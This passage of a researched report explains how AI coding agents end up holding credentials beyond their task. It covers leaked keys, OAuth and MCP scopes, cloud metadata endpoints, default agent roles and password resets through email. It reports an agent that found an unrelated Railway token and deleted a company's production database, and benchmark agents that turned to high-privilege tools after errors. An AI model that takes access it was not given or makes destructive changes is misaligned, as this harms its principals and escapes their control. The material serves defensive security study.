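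Two studies of Claude Code's saved commands report how many packages or repositories they covered. Lakera, which sells AI security products, scanned about 46,500 packages in public software registries. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 packages included the settings file and that 33 of those files, in 30 packages, held live credentials. That is about one in 13 of the files and one in 1,550 of the packages scanned. Apiiro, another security vendor, found 104,185 copies of the file on public GitHub. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, Apiiro identified 2,539 secrets in 1,994 of 103,617 repositories, or just under 2%. Common scanners tend to miss such secrets because a database password in the middle of a typed command looks like any other word.

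### How long leaked keys keep working

GitGuardian retests a set of credentials that it confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% of them still worked in January 2025, and over 64% in January 2026. If the remaining credentials kept failing at that pace, half of them would still work in 2033. The set excludes credentials that owners revoked before GitGuardian tested them, so the typical leaked credential probably stops working sooner, but one that still works after the first weeks seems likely to keep working for years.

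Demir and colleagues offer an independent check. They took the keys that worked in September 2025 and looked for them in older copies of the same web pages. The keys had been public for 12 months on average, and some for 60 months, the furthest back the researchers looked. This method also favours long-lived keys, because a key revoked in August could not enter the sample.

The researchers then wrote to the owners of the affected sites. Within two weeks, the number of exposures on the sites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number of working keys fell by only about a quarter, from 1,175 to 865. After almost six months, 660 keys still worked, 56% of the original 1,175. Some of the emails bounced, and the researchers reached only 71% of the sites, so some owners may never have known about the exposure. Others evidently knew and removed the key from the page without revoking it.

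Removing a key from a page is much easier than replacing it. A team that revokes a key has to find every program that uses it, or something will break, and GitGuardian attributes much of the delay to this. Owners revoked 55% of the Amazon keys within two weeks, but only one Telegram key. An agent that can read old versions of a repository can use a deleted key just as well as one in the current files, as long as the service still accepts it.

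### Agents that read and publish credentials

Experiments with planted credentials suggest that agents read them during ordinary work. Kevin Roleke put realistic fake secrets into six software projects and asked several coding agents to look around the code and help with the setup. Every agent leaked at least one secret in every project on every run. As Roleke acknowledges, the request all but asked them to open configuration files, so the result is weak evidence about tasks unrelated to configuration. But the request is a common one that a new team member might make on the first day.

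When an agent reads a file, the text normally goes to the company that runs the model, and it may also end up in logs or in the agent's later answers. The software around the model can send more than the model requests. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* describes a researcher who recorded the network traffic of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. The agent was uploading developers' entire repositories to cloud storage, and the traffic contained a planted key and database password from a `.env` file, both unaltered.

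*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article, reports that a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the machine's variables and exposed live passwords. It also describes ten sessions in which an assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files, exposing production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system. The story comes from a security vendor and relies partly on the assistant's own account of what it did, which is weaker evidence than a log of its commands. The sequence is still plausible. An agent that needs one setting will often print all of them, credentials included, because that takes a single short command.

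Agents also help to publish credentials. GitGuardian found a leaked secret in 3.2% of public commits from 2025 that named Claude Code as a co-author, compared with an average of 1.5% for public commits overall. The rate for Claude Code peaked at 31 secrets per thousand commits in August but had fallen to 13 by December, about the same as for commits by people alone. For much of the year, Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long, which could explain much of the gap even if each line was no more likely to contain a secret. The comparison doesn't separate the agent's influence from that of the people who chose to use it, many of whom may have been new to programming.

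In 539 of the 1,105 affected repositories in Apiiro's study, Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the settings file containing the exposed secrets. In each case, a person had approved the original command, and may well have approved the commit, without noticing the password in either.

### Private machines

Nearly all these figures come from public files, whereas agents mostly run on private machines. The public files are not a representative sample of the private ones. Developers usually tell Git to exclude `.env` files because they contain credentials, and Claude Code tries to exclude its own settings file too, so the copies on GitHub are the ones these precautions missed.

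Keys on private machines may also stay valid longer than keys in public repositories. GitHub blocks some common types of key before they become public, and some cloud providers automatically disable keys they find in public places. Neither safeguard covers a key that sits unnoticed in a developer's home directory. A company's keys may also give access to more, since many public repositories are exercises or abandoned projects. But a well-run company may keep its credentials in a separate vault and leave few elsewhere.

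The best large-scale evidence from private machines comes from Shai-Hulud 2, malicious software that spread through packages on npm, a public collection of JavaScript code. When somebody installed an infected package, the software searched the machine for credentials. GitGuardian analysed the resulting data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 distinct secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. That is about one working secret for every two machines, but the secrets were unevenly spread, with about 5% of the machines holding more than a hundred, working or not. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting it from one `.env` file would often leave other copies that an agent could find.

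All of these machines had installed an infected package, so they are not a random sample either. Build servers, which do the same job as the pipeline in the nine-item example, made up 59% of them. GitGuardian believes its count is too low, because the malicious software did not search code editors' caches or the folders where agents keep their memory.

To learn what its own agent will find, a company has to run a scanner on the machine where the agent works, under the agent's account, and test what turns up, because these rates can't predict the result for a particular company. It can test more thoroughly than any outside researcher because it can also try the passwords on its internal systems.

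## Why can one token do more than it was issued for?

A token can do more than its owner intended because the service that receives it checks whether it is valid and whether its scope covers the request, but cannot check what the owner created it for. In April 2026, an agent deleted a company's production database with a token that the owner says he had created for managing web addresses.

### The PocketOS incident

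PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.

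The agent needed a token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single `volumeDelete` request, naming a volume, to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give the company instructions. The volume held the production data that PocketOS's customers were using, and the API deleted it immediately, without asking for confirmation. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

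Crane says he created the token only to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of the company's services, and that nothing on Railway's site warned him it could do more. Information Age reports that when people on social media suggested PocketOS had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Nobody had granted the agent permission to delete the database, but it had the authority to do so as soon as it could read the file containing the token.

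Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, gives the company's version in a blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, and adds that the token had account scope, Railway's broadest, which covers every workspace the user belongs to. He concedes that the narrower choices were not obvious when someone created a token. Crane claims that Railway's tokens cannot be limited at all, but Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace or project, and says a project token can cover just one environment.

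A token for the staging environment would have prevented the deletion. But to manage the live service's domains, Crane would have needed a token that covered production, and that token might also have been able to delete the production volume. OAuth is the only option on Abdelwahab's list with any mention of limits more specific than where a token works, and Railway designed it for other companies' apps. So Crane's complaint that he couldn't limit the token to one kind of operation seems fair.

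Reports differ on whether PocketOS got its data back. Techzine wrote that the company could not fully recover the last few months, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* also described months of data as wiped out. Both reflect Crane's first account, given when his newest usable backup was three months old. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) calls the restoration apparently complete, and Abdelwahab agrees, explaining that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

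The agent's own explanation is weak evidence of why it deleted the volume. When Crane asked, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated its rules. Crane treats this as a confession, and a security executive quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* calls it revealing. But a language model asked to explain a mistake writes a plausible continuation of the conversation, and an angry question about a deleted database is likely to produce an apology whatever led to the command. The rule the agent quoted also forbids destructive git commands, and `volumeDelete` isn't a git command. The request and the token are better evidence, since Crane and Railway describe them in much the same way.

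### Purpose, scope and what the service accepts

Crane intended the token for managing domains, but that purpose was recorded nowhere except perhaps in his notes. Railway's records gave the token's scope as the whole account. What the API let the token do also depended on how Railway had chosen to handle each request within that scope. Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their projects, kept deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind, but the API did not.

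After the incident, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour delay (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). This made every existing account token less dangerous without changing its scope. Conversely, if a provider adds an operation to its API, old tokens with a broad scope may be able to use it, although nobody had that operation in mind when they created the tokens.

A service can also accept requests that no sensible scope would allow. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers, describes servers that required a fixed token but used predictable or even empty values for it. Writing down a narrow purpose for such a token would have made no difference.

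### How OAuth issues scopes and tokens

Many large online services give other companies' programs access through OAuth, a standard that lets people share part of an account without sharing the password. It usually works like this:

1. The program sends the user to the service's own sign-in page, with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The user signs in and sees a consent screen that describes those scopes.
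3. If the user agrees, the service sends the program a one-time code.
4. The program exchanges the code for an access token and often a refresh token.
5. The program includes the access token in each request, and the service checks that it is still valid and that its scope covers the request.

An access token often expires after an hour or so. A refresh token lasts much longer, sometimes until somebody revokes it, and the program can exchange it for new access tokens without asking the user again. The new tokens can't have a wider scope than the user agreed to, but they can keep the same scope for months after the user has forgotten the consent screen. An agent that finds an access token in an old log file will probably find that it has expired, while a refresh token from the same file may still work. (Attackers have used stolen OAuth tokens in several large breaches.)

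OAuth lets each service define its own scopes, and some are very broad. GitHub's documentation for OAuth apps describes the `repo` scope as full access to public and private repositories, including reading and writing code. An OAuth app that only needs to read one private repository must still ask for this scope, though GitHub offers finer permissions through a different type of app. Google's broadest Gmail scope lets a program read, write, send and permanently delete all of a user's email. Google recommends narrower scopes for programs that don't need to delete messages permanently.

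A program can normally do only what both the scope and the user's own permissions allow. If a new employee with access to three repositories authorises a program with the `repo` scope, the program can reach those three. If a promotion later gives the employee access to three hundred, the program can usually reach those too, without a new token or another consent screen. This may partly explain why the working GitHub tokens that Demir and colleagues found differed so much in reach.

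### Tool servers that share one token

Suppose a company runs an MCP server that connects its agents to its office software, using one token that covers calendars, email and files. One agent books meeting rooms and another drafts sales reports. The office software receives the same token with every request, so it can't distinguish one agent's requests from the other's. Like Hardy's compiler, the server uses its own authority to carry out others' requests, and only its code prevents the agent that books rooms from reading email. If that code has a bug, or offers every agent a general search tool, both agents can use much of what the token covers.

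Requiring the agents to sign in to the server doesn't solve this, because the server's access to the office software is arranged separately. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 119 of the 2,428 servers they found using OAuth, and 81 of those tested also obtained access to another service on the user's behalf. The 119 were the servers they could test safely from start to finish, so the share may differ among the rest.

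Many servers don't check who is calling. Of the 7,973 live servers that Zhou and colleagues found on the internet, 41% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30% used OAuth. *Exposed by Design* reports a higher share without OAuth, 380 out of 414, probably because it examined a different selection of servers. Most of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one let anyone search more than 5,000 internal business records, including customers' names and addresses.

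A server's token also tends to become broader over time. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems, describes how developers request more scopes when they add features but keep those scopes when they remove the features. It also notes that someone who manipulates an agent gains the combined access of all its tools. One little-used tool with a broad token can therefore add more to that access than several tools with narrow tokens.

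### How much privilege agent tools have and use

*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the source code of 2,562 MCP servers. Of these, 1,438 (56%) used network functions, 1,237 (48%) used system functions, such as those that start other programs, and 613 (24%) used functions that read or write files. Only 25 used functions that work directly with memory.

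These figures show that many servers use powerful functions, but not how many have more power than they need. A tool that fetches web pages, for example, has to use the network. Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular servers carry more risk, because servers with at most ten GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, accounted for 1,837 function calls. But the totals in that comparison add up to 2,562, the number of servers in the study, so they seem to count servers, not calls. On that reading, the 1,837 shows only that most servers have few stars, and the more popular servers use system functions more often (91% of those with 1,001 to 10,000 stars, compared with 45% of those with at most ten).

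*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures agents' use of unnecessary privilege in 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that could complete it. Three were ordinary tools, and three had higher privileges, such as direct access to a database instead of the normal form for changing one record. The researchers made the ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection, to see how agents would react. They counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

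Six of the eleven models chose a tool with more privilege than the task needed in more than 30% of tasks. Errors made this much more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only 5 tasks, but did so in another 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. For one small model, it cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and for another model they rose.

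*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the test on eight models, seven of which Yang and colleagues had also tested. It also counted runs in which the agent used a high-privilege tool at any point. Under the original measure, an agent isn't over-privileged if it tries all three ordinary tools once before using a high-privilege one. But in the later version of the test, every ordinary tool works on the second attempt, so the agent still didn't need the high-privilege tool.

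| Model | Over-privileged, Yang and colleagues | Over-privileged, Parkinson and colleagues | Any high-privilege use, Parkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
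| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |

The two studies agree fairly well on most models but not on Llama, which often responded to an error in the second study by calling a tool that didn't exist. Claude's figures are low, but it completed only 20% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. The choice of measure matters a lot for Kimi, which looks fairly careful by the original measure but used a high-privilege tool in seven out of eight tasks.

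Parkinson and colleagues also tried adding a note to each tool stating its privilege level. This halved Qwen3.5's over-privileged choices, from 38.4% to 19.1%, but its use of high-privilege tools at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. The notes mostly led it to try the ordinary tools first. Adding an instruction to prefer low privilege and retry at the same level reduced its use of high-privilege tools at any point to 39.3%.

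The PocketOS agent also turned to something more powerful after hitting an obstacle, but nobody had offered it the Railway token as a tool. The benchmark measures how agents choose among the tools they are offered, so we can't use it to estimate how often they look for credentials they weren't offered.

### Broad scopes and consent prompts

Broad scopes save users from repeated interruptions. If a program had to ask about every folder and operation, people would see prompts all day, and an overnight job would wait until someone was available to approve it. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts have long relied on Railway's API to carry out a valid request without further confirmation. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, but this would also stop any script that deletes old volumes for good reasons.

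Research on phone apps suggests that extra prompts would give limited protection anyway. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions when they installed an app, and 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. At the time, Android showed all of an app's permissions on one screen before installation, much as an OAuth consent screen does. Coding agents often ask before individual commands instead, but Apiiro found approved commands that contained passwords, which suggests that people don't always read those prompts closely either.

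This evidence also weakens the case for asking once for a broad scope, because users who don't read the consent screen haven't knowingly accepted what it allows. A provider can narrow access without adding prompts by changing the default. Abdelwahab says the easiest path through Railway's token page led to more access than the work required. If that path had led to a token for one project, Crane would have had no extra question to answer, and the agent couldn't have reached his other projects.

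## What does code running in the cloud inherit from its host?

Code running on a cloud machine can usually obtain credentials for any role assigned to the machine, even if nobody has given the code a key. That is why controlling the pipeline in the nine-item example also gave access to its cloud role. An agent that writes and runs code on such a machine gets access to the role the same way.

### Why cloud platforms supply credentials

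A program in the cloud has to prove its identity each time it uses another service, such as file storage. The older method is to create a long-lived key and copy it to every machine that needs it. *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the drawbacks of doing this on EC2, the AWS service for renting virtual machines. Delivering a key safely to each machine is hard, especially when the platform starts machines automatically, and every copy has to be replaced when the key changes. The copies also tend to become stray credentials.

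Workload credentials, which the platform supplies automatically to the code on a machine, avoid both problems. An administrator attaches a role to the machine, and the code there receives temporary credentials for that role. Because these credentials expire, a leaked copy soon stops working. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, new credentials become available at least five minutes before the old ones expire.

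Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), based on thousands of the monitoring company's customers, recommends workload credentials on the three largest cloud platforms, but these credentials haven't displaced long-lived keys. Among AWS users with an active key, the share whose key was more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. The equivalent share rose from about 17% to 29% on Google Cloud, but has fallen since 2024 on Microsoft's platform, to about 13%. An agent on a cloud machine may well find both old keys in the machine's files and a role attached to the machine.

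### The metadata endpoint

Most cloud machines get their workload credentials from a metadata endpoint, a local network address that also supplies settings such as the machine's name. The address is nearly always `169.254.169.254`, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1552.005 Cloud Instance Metadata API Mappings* calls the de facto standard across providers. This address is link-local, so normally only software on the machine can reach it. On AWS, a program sends the endpoint a web request naming the attached role and receives an access key, a secret key, a token and an expiry time.

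Programmers rarely write this request themselves. According to AWS's *IMDS credential provider*, Amazon's programming tools request credentials from the endpoint by default when they have no other valid ones. An agent can therefore write a short script that lists the company's stored files, and the script will work through ambient authority, even though it contains no credential and the agent has never seen one. Setting an environment variable can stop Amazon's tools from making this request, but it has no effect on code that contacts the address directly.

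AWS warns in *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance* that "potentially any software running on the instance" can view the metadata. That software can also view the start-up scripts that administrators store there, and AWS advises against putting passwords in them.

A machine on EC2 can have only one role at a time. If a web server, a backup program and an agent share a machine, the role has to include the permissions all three need, and each of them can use all of those permissions.

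A program on another machine can also use the credentials if it supplies all three secret values, because cloud services accept requests from the open internet. A company can add rules that reject requests from unfamiliar networks or accounts. Datadog found such rules at 55% of AWS customers, but most of those companies had applied them to individual storage folders, and very few had applied them across the whole organisation.

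### The Capital One breach

In 2019, an intruder used a firewall's workload credentials to copy the records of about 100 million people from the American bank Capital One. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), the bank found out after a stranger emailed on 17 July to say that some of its data seemed to be on GitHub. The file there contained three commands and a list of more than 700 of the bank's storage folders, which AWS calls buckets.

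The first command obtained credentials for a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role". A WAF, or web application firewall, sits in front of a website and filters visitors' requests. The second command used the role to list the bank's buckets, and the third copied the contents of the buckets it could read. Capital One ran the commands and confirmed that they worked.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) accuses Paige Thompson, a former employee of a cloud company, of scanning its customers' servers for firewalls misconfigured in a way that let outside commands through to run on the servers. The indictment alleges that she took data from more than 30 organisations and used some of their machines to mine cryptocurrency. A Seattle jury convicted her of wire fraud and computer intrusion in June 2022.

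Neither document mentions the metadata endpoint. Security specialists usually explain the first command as server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send a request to an address the outsider chooses. The outsider can't reach `169.254.169.254` on the bank's machine, but the firewall can. Acting as a confused deputy, the firewall requests its own role's credentials from the endpoint and passes the reply back to the outsider. This explanation fits the complaint's description of the first command, but the complaint doesn't prove it.

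The forged request gave the intruder only the firewall's role. The loss was so large because that role could read credit card applications, which a firewall does not seem to need. According to the complaint, the role did not ordinarily list buckets. In more than six months, it had opened one of the stolen files only once, on the day of the theft. The credentials also worked outside the bank's network, where the intruder ran the commands through anonymising services.

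Capital One said the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and six million in Canada (Krebs on Security, 2019). It counted about 140,000 American Social Security numbers among the data, compared with about 120,000 in the complaint, and said that more than 99% of its customers' Social Security numbers were not compromised.

### What the second version of Amazon's service stops

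AWS released a second version of its metadata service in November 2019, less than four months after Thompson's arrest. PortSwigger's *‘Belt and suspenders’ protections added to metadata services* connects one of its protections to the type of firewall mistake behind the breach. Under version 1, a program needs only one ordinary request, of the kind a browser sends to load a page. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes the steps in version 2:

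1. The program sends a PUT request, a less common type that normally uploads something.
2. The endpoint returns a session token, which lasts for up to six hours and works only from that machine.
3. The program includes the session token in every later request, including the one for the role's credentials.

AWS studied misconfigured firewalls and found that the vast majority don't forward PUT requests, so an outsider can't use them to complete the first step, getting a session token. Some other proxies do forward PUT requests, but they usually add a header with the original sender's address, and the endpoint doesn't issue a session token to any request with that header.

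The hop limit protects machines that forward network traffic. Every packet carries a counter, which each device lowers by one when it forwards the packet. If the counter reaches zero, the device discards the packet. By default, AWS sets the counter to one on the reply that contains the session token, so a program on the machine receives the reply directly, but the reply can't travel any further.

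Version 2 would probably have stopped the Capital One theft if the firewall could forward only ordinary requests. The complaint is unclear on this point because it describes commands "executed by" the server. If the intruder could run any command on the machine, version 2 would have made no difference.

An agent's tool that only fetches web pages resembles the forwarding programs AWS warns about. Under version 1, a malicious email could cause the agent to fetch the credentials as if they were a web page. Version 2 blocks this if the tool can't send a PUT request. But an agent that can run commands can follow all three steps.

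| Where the request comes from | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A firewall that forwards an outsider's ordinary request | credentials | refused |
| An agent's tool that can only fetch web pages | credentials | refused |
| Code that the agent runs directly on the machine | credentials | credentials |
| Code in a container, hop limit 1 | credentials | usually no reply |
| Code in a container, hop limit 2 | credentials | credentials |

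A container often has its own small network inside the machine, so traffic to it takes an extra hop. This can stop ordinary software in containers from working, so AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* suggests considering a hop limit of two. AWS's *IMDSv2* gives two as the default for Amazon Linux 2023, the company's operating system. A team might put an agent in a container to isolate it from the rest of the machine, but with this setting the agent could still obtain the machine's role.

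Version 2 also protects a machine only if the machine rejects version 1. Datadog Security Labs found that 21% of EC2 machines required version 2 in 2023 and 32% in 2024. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that the share was about half by 2025. If nobody has chosen a version for the machine, the account or the system image, a new machine still accepts both, according to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*.

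To keep code on the machine from using the role, an administrator can switch off the endpoint, but this breaks any program that relies on it. A local firewall rule can instead block the agent's user account from reaching the endpoint, as long as the agent can't gain administrator rights and remove the rule. The simplest solution is to give the agent a separate machine that has no role, or one whose role grants only the permissions the agent needs.

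### Defaults on Google Cloud, Azure and Kubernetes

An EC2 machine has no role until somebody attaches one, and without one, an agent on the machine gets no useful workload credentials. Google Cloud, by contrast, normally gives a new virtual machine a default service account (an account for programs). For years, Google automatically gave this account the Editor role, which can change or delete most things in a project. In organisations created since May 2024, Google blocks this automatic grant unless an administrator allows it, but the grant may still be in place in older organisations.

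The machine's scopes narrow this access. By default, they let code on the machine write logs and read stored files, but not change them. Google recommends that administrators set a broad scope and control access through the role instead. If an administrator sets the broad scope but leaves the old Editor role in place, any code on the machine can use nearly everything in the project.

Azure's equivalent is the managed identity. An administrator has to enable one for a machine, and it has no permissions on the customer's resources until someone assigns it a role. This default is safer than Google's old one, although the administrator may still choose too broad a role.

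Google and Azure require a specific header, an extra line in the request, before their metadata endpoints reply. An earlier edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* describes their protections as analogous to version 2 of the AWS metadata service. AWS considers a fixed header weaker, because many request-forgery flaws let an outsider add headers. The difference hardly matters for code running on the machine, which can send whatever the endpoint requires.

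Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on a group of machines called a cluster, delivers a workload credential as a file. It runs containers in units called pods, and each pod has a service account. By default, Kubernetes places a token for that account in every container, at `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount/token`. Programs use the token to give instructions to the cluster. In current versions, tokens expire and also stop working when the pod is deleted.

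The token's permissions depend on the service account. With the standard permission system, the default account can do little more than look up which operations exist. But if an administrator gives that account more permissions to make one program work, every pod that uses it gets them too.

Kubernetes mounts a service account token in containers by default, so an agent that can only read files can pick it up, even if it can't send requests to a metadata endpoint. An administrator can keep the token out by setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` for the pod or the service account, which is sensible for most agents because they have no reason to manage the cluster. The setting doesn't block the underlying machine's metadata endpoint, though, so code in the container may still be able to obtain credentials for that machine's role.

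### Default roles on hosted agent platforms

Cloud providers also offer platforms that run customers' agents. A developer supplies the code, and the platform or its setup tool often creates the agent's role. In two cases from 2025 and 2026, researchers found that the default role gave an agent far more access than its task required.

The first case concerns a starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. AWS advertises the automatic role as an instant setup with all the permissions an agent needs to run. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the role applied to the whole AWS account instead of the new agent's own resources. The agent could:

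- read and alter the stored conversations of every other agent
- download the container image of any program in the account's image store
- start any other agent
- run code in any of the account's code interpreters, which are hosted environments with roles of their own.

The last two permissions make the closure much larger than the role. If an agent with harmless duties can run code in an interpreter whose role can read customer data, the agent can reach that data too. Access to another agent's conversations required a hard-to-guess identifier as well as permission, much as the bank account in the nine-item example required a phone. But Unit 42 found the identifier in an image that the default role could download, so that role provided both the permission and the identifier.

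Unit 42 reported this to AWS in November 2025. AWS agreed that the automatic roles don't follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing, and advised customers to create narrower roles for live agents. *AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the toolkit still shipped with the broad role.

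The second case is Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine. By default, its AI agents ran as a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that its services can act on a customer's resources. Unit 42's *Double Agents* reports deploying an agent with a tool that requested this account's credentials from the metadata endpoint. The credentials gave read access to every storage bucket in the customer's project and to restricted software images in a project belonging to Google.

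The experiment shows what any code in the same position could reach, but not how often an ordinary agent would steal credentials, because the researchers built this one to do so. The credentials' fixed scopes also covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, but they didn't give access to anyone's email because the service agent had no matching permissions by default. Unit 42 still criticises the scopes because customers couldn't narrow them and a later grant of permissions could make them usable.

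Another security company, XM Cyber, found two ways for a Vertex AI user with few permissions to take over Google's service agents, which often have permissions across a whole project. Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended". After Unit 42's report, Google changed its deployment process and documented more clearly which accounts Vertex AI uses. It also recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own account that has only the permissions their AI agent needs.

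There is little good evidence on how common such roles are. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) says 18% of organisations have overprivileged AI identities, but Tenable sells cloud security tools, and the figure doesn't show how many of those organisations' agents are overprivileged. A warning in the documentation doesn't change existing roles, so an agent that a developer launched with the broad default role for a test will keep that role in live use until somebody replaces it.

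## Why does control of an email inbox open other accounts?

Most websites let people reset a forgotten password by showing that they can read email sent to the account's registered address. Anyone else who can read that email can also reset the password, so control of an inbox usually brings control of many other accounts. In the nine-item example, access to the mailbox gave access to the supplier account in this way.

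A typical reset has four steps:

1. Someone enters an email address on the site's "forgot password" page.
2. The site sends a link or a short code to that address.
3. Someone opens the link or types in the code.
4. The site lets that person choose a new password.

Requesting a password reset takes only an email address, which is rarely secret. The reset link or code is a short-lived credential that the site accepts from anyone who presents it. *Web password recovery* (2018) warns that a reset message may reach a third party, who could use it to take over the account. This can happen if a user forwards the message or no longer owns the address.

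Permission to read a mailbox also lets a program change things in other accounts. A program with read-only access can read a password reset link for an online shop, and whoever opens the link can set a new password and place orders. A reviewer who treats "read" permissions as safer than "write" permissions would underestimate this risk.

The messages in a mailbox can reveal which accounts depend on it. The mailbox's settings don't list these accounts, because the user registered the address separately at each site. *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs*, a thesis at ETH Zurich, proposes using a person's email archive, among other sources, to work out which accounts they have and how these are connected. An agent that can search the archive could do much the same.

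### How many websites rely on email alone

Li, Wang and Sun (2018), in *Email as a Master Key*, examined the 500 websites with the most traffic. They could create accounts on 245 of them, and 239 of those had a way to recover an account. The researchers then worked out how many accounts an intruder could enter with nothing but the user's mailbox:

| Condition, added to those above it | Websites (of 239) |
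|---|---|
| Email is part of at least one recovery method | 232 |
| Email alone is enough to reset the password | 213 |
| The intruder can also find out the username | 201 |
| The site doesn't block an unusual login | 194 |

To test the last condition, they logged in from the same computer every day for a week. Three weeks later, they tried again with a different browser and operating system, over a connection that appeared to come from another country. Only 14 of the 239 sites blocked them or asked for further proof.

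The final figure, 81%, assumes that the user has not turned on a second factor (another proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone). Only 35 of the sites offered one, and all 35 left it off by default. The sample leaves out most online banks because the researchers couldn't open accounts there. None of the six financial sites they examined allowed a reset by email alone.

An intruder could then do more on some sites than on others. At the time, eBay let users change the delivery address without re-entering their payment details, while Amazon required the full details for any new address.

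### Account access graphs

Which accounts a particular mailbox opens depends on how its owner has set up each one, so a count of websites can't show it. *User account access graphs*, by Hammann, Radomirović, Sasse and Basin, presents graphs that can show this for one person. *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, by Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), restates those graphs' definitions and applies them to real users.

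Each point in the graph is an account, a device or a credential, such as a fingerprint. An arrow into an account means that the item it starts from helps to open that account. If several arrows into an account share a colour other than black, the user needs all the items they start from. Arrows of different colours are alternatives, and a black arrow means that one item is enough. The colours express the same "and" and "or" rules as the closure procedure.

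The graph has a separate point for an open session, in which a device is already signed in to an account. Someone who picks up an unlocked phone can often read the owner's email but can't change the email password without entering the old one. An agent with permission to read a mailbox is in much the same position.

Hammann and colleagues say an account has a backdoor if a given attacker can open it with the help of a recovery method, but not through the normal login alone. Backdoors carry over from one account to the next. If a person uses a Google account to sign in to other services, a backdoor into the Google account is also a backdoor into those services.

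The researchers drew graphs for 20 people in early 2020, with 30 to 59 points each. In three cases, a person had two mailboxes that were each other's recovery address, so anyone who got into one could open the other. People can easily set this up by accident. Someone locked out of a mailbox can't read a reset message sent there, so the email provider asks for an address elsewhere. The study shows how such connections arise but can't establish how common they are, because the participants were mostly young volunteers and the interviewers didn't try to list every account.

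### A five-account example

Suppose a shop owner has five accounts: a mailbox, an online store, file storage, a social network and an accounting service. She registered the last four with her mailbox address, and each site lets her reset her password by email alone. She then gives an assistant permission to read the mailbox. If the assistant can also open web pages, it can reset the other four passwords and get into those accounts too.

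She protects the accounting service with an authenticator app, which shows a new code on her phone about every 30 seconds. The service now requires a code from the app both to log in and to reset the password, and the assistant doesn't have the app. In the graph, two arrows of the same colour, one from the mailbox and one from the app, replace the black arrow from the mailbox to the accounting service.

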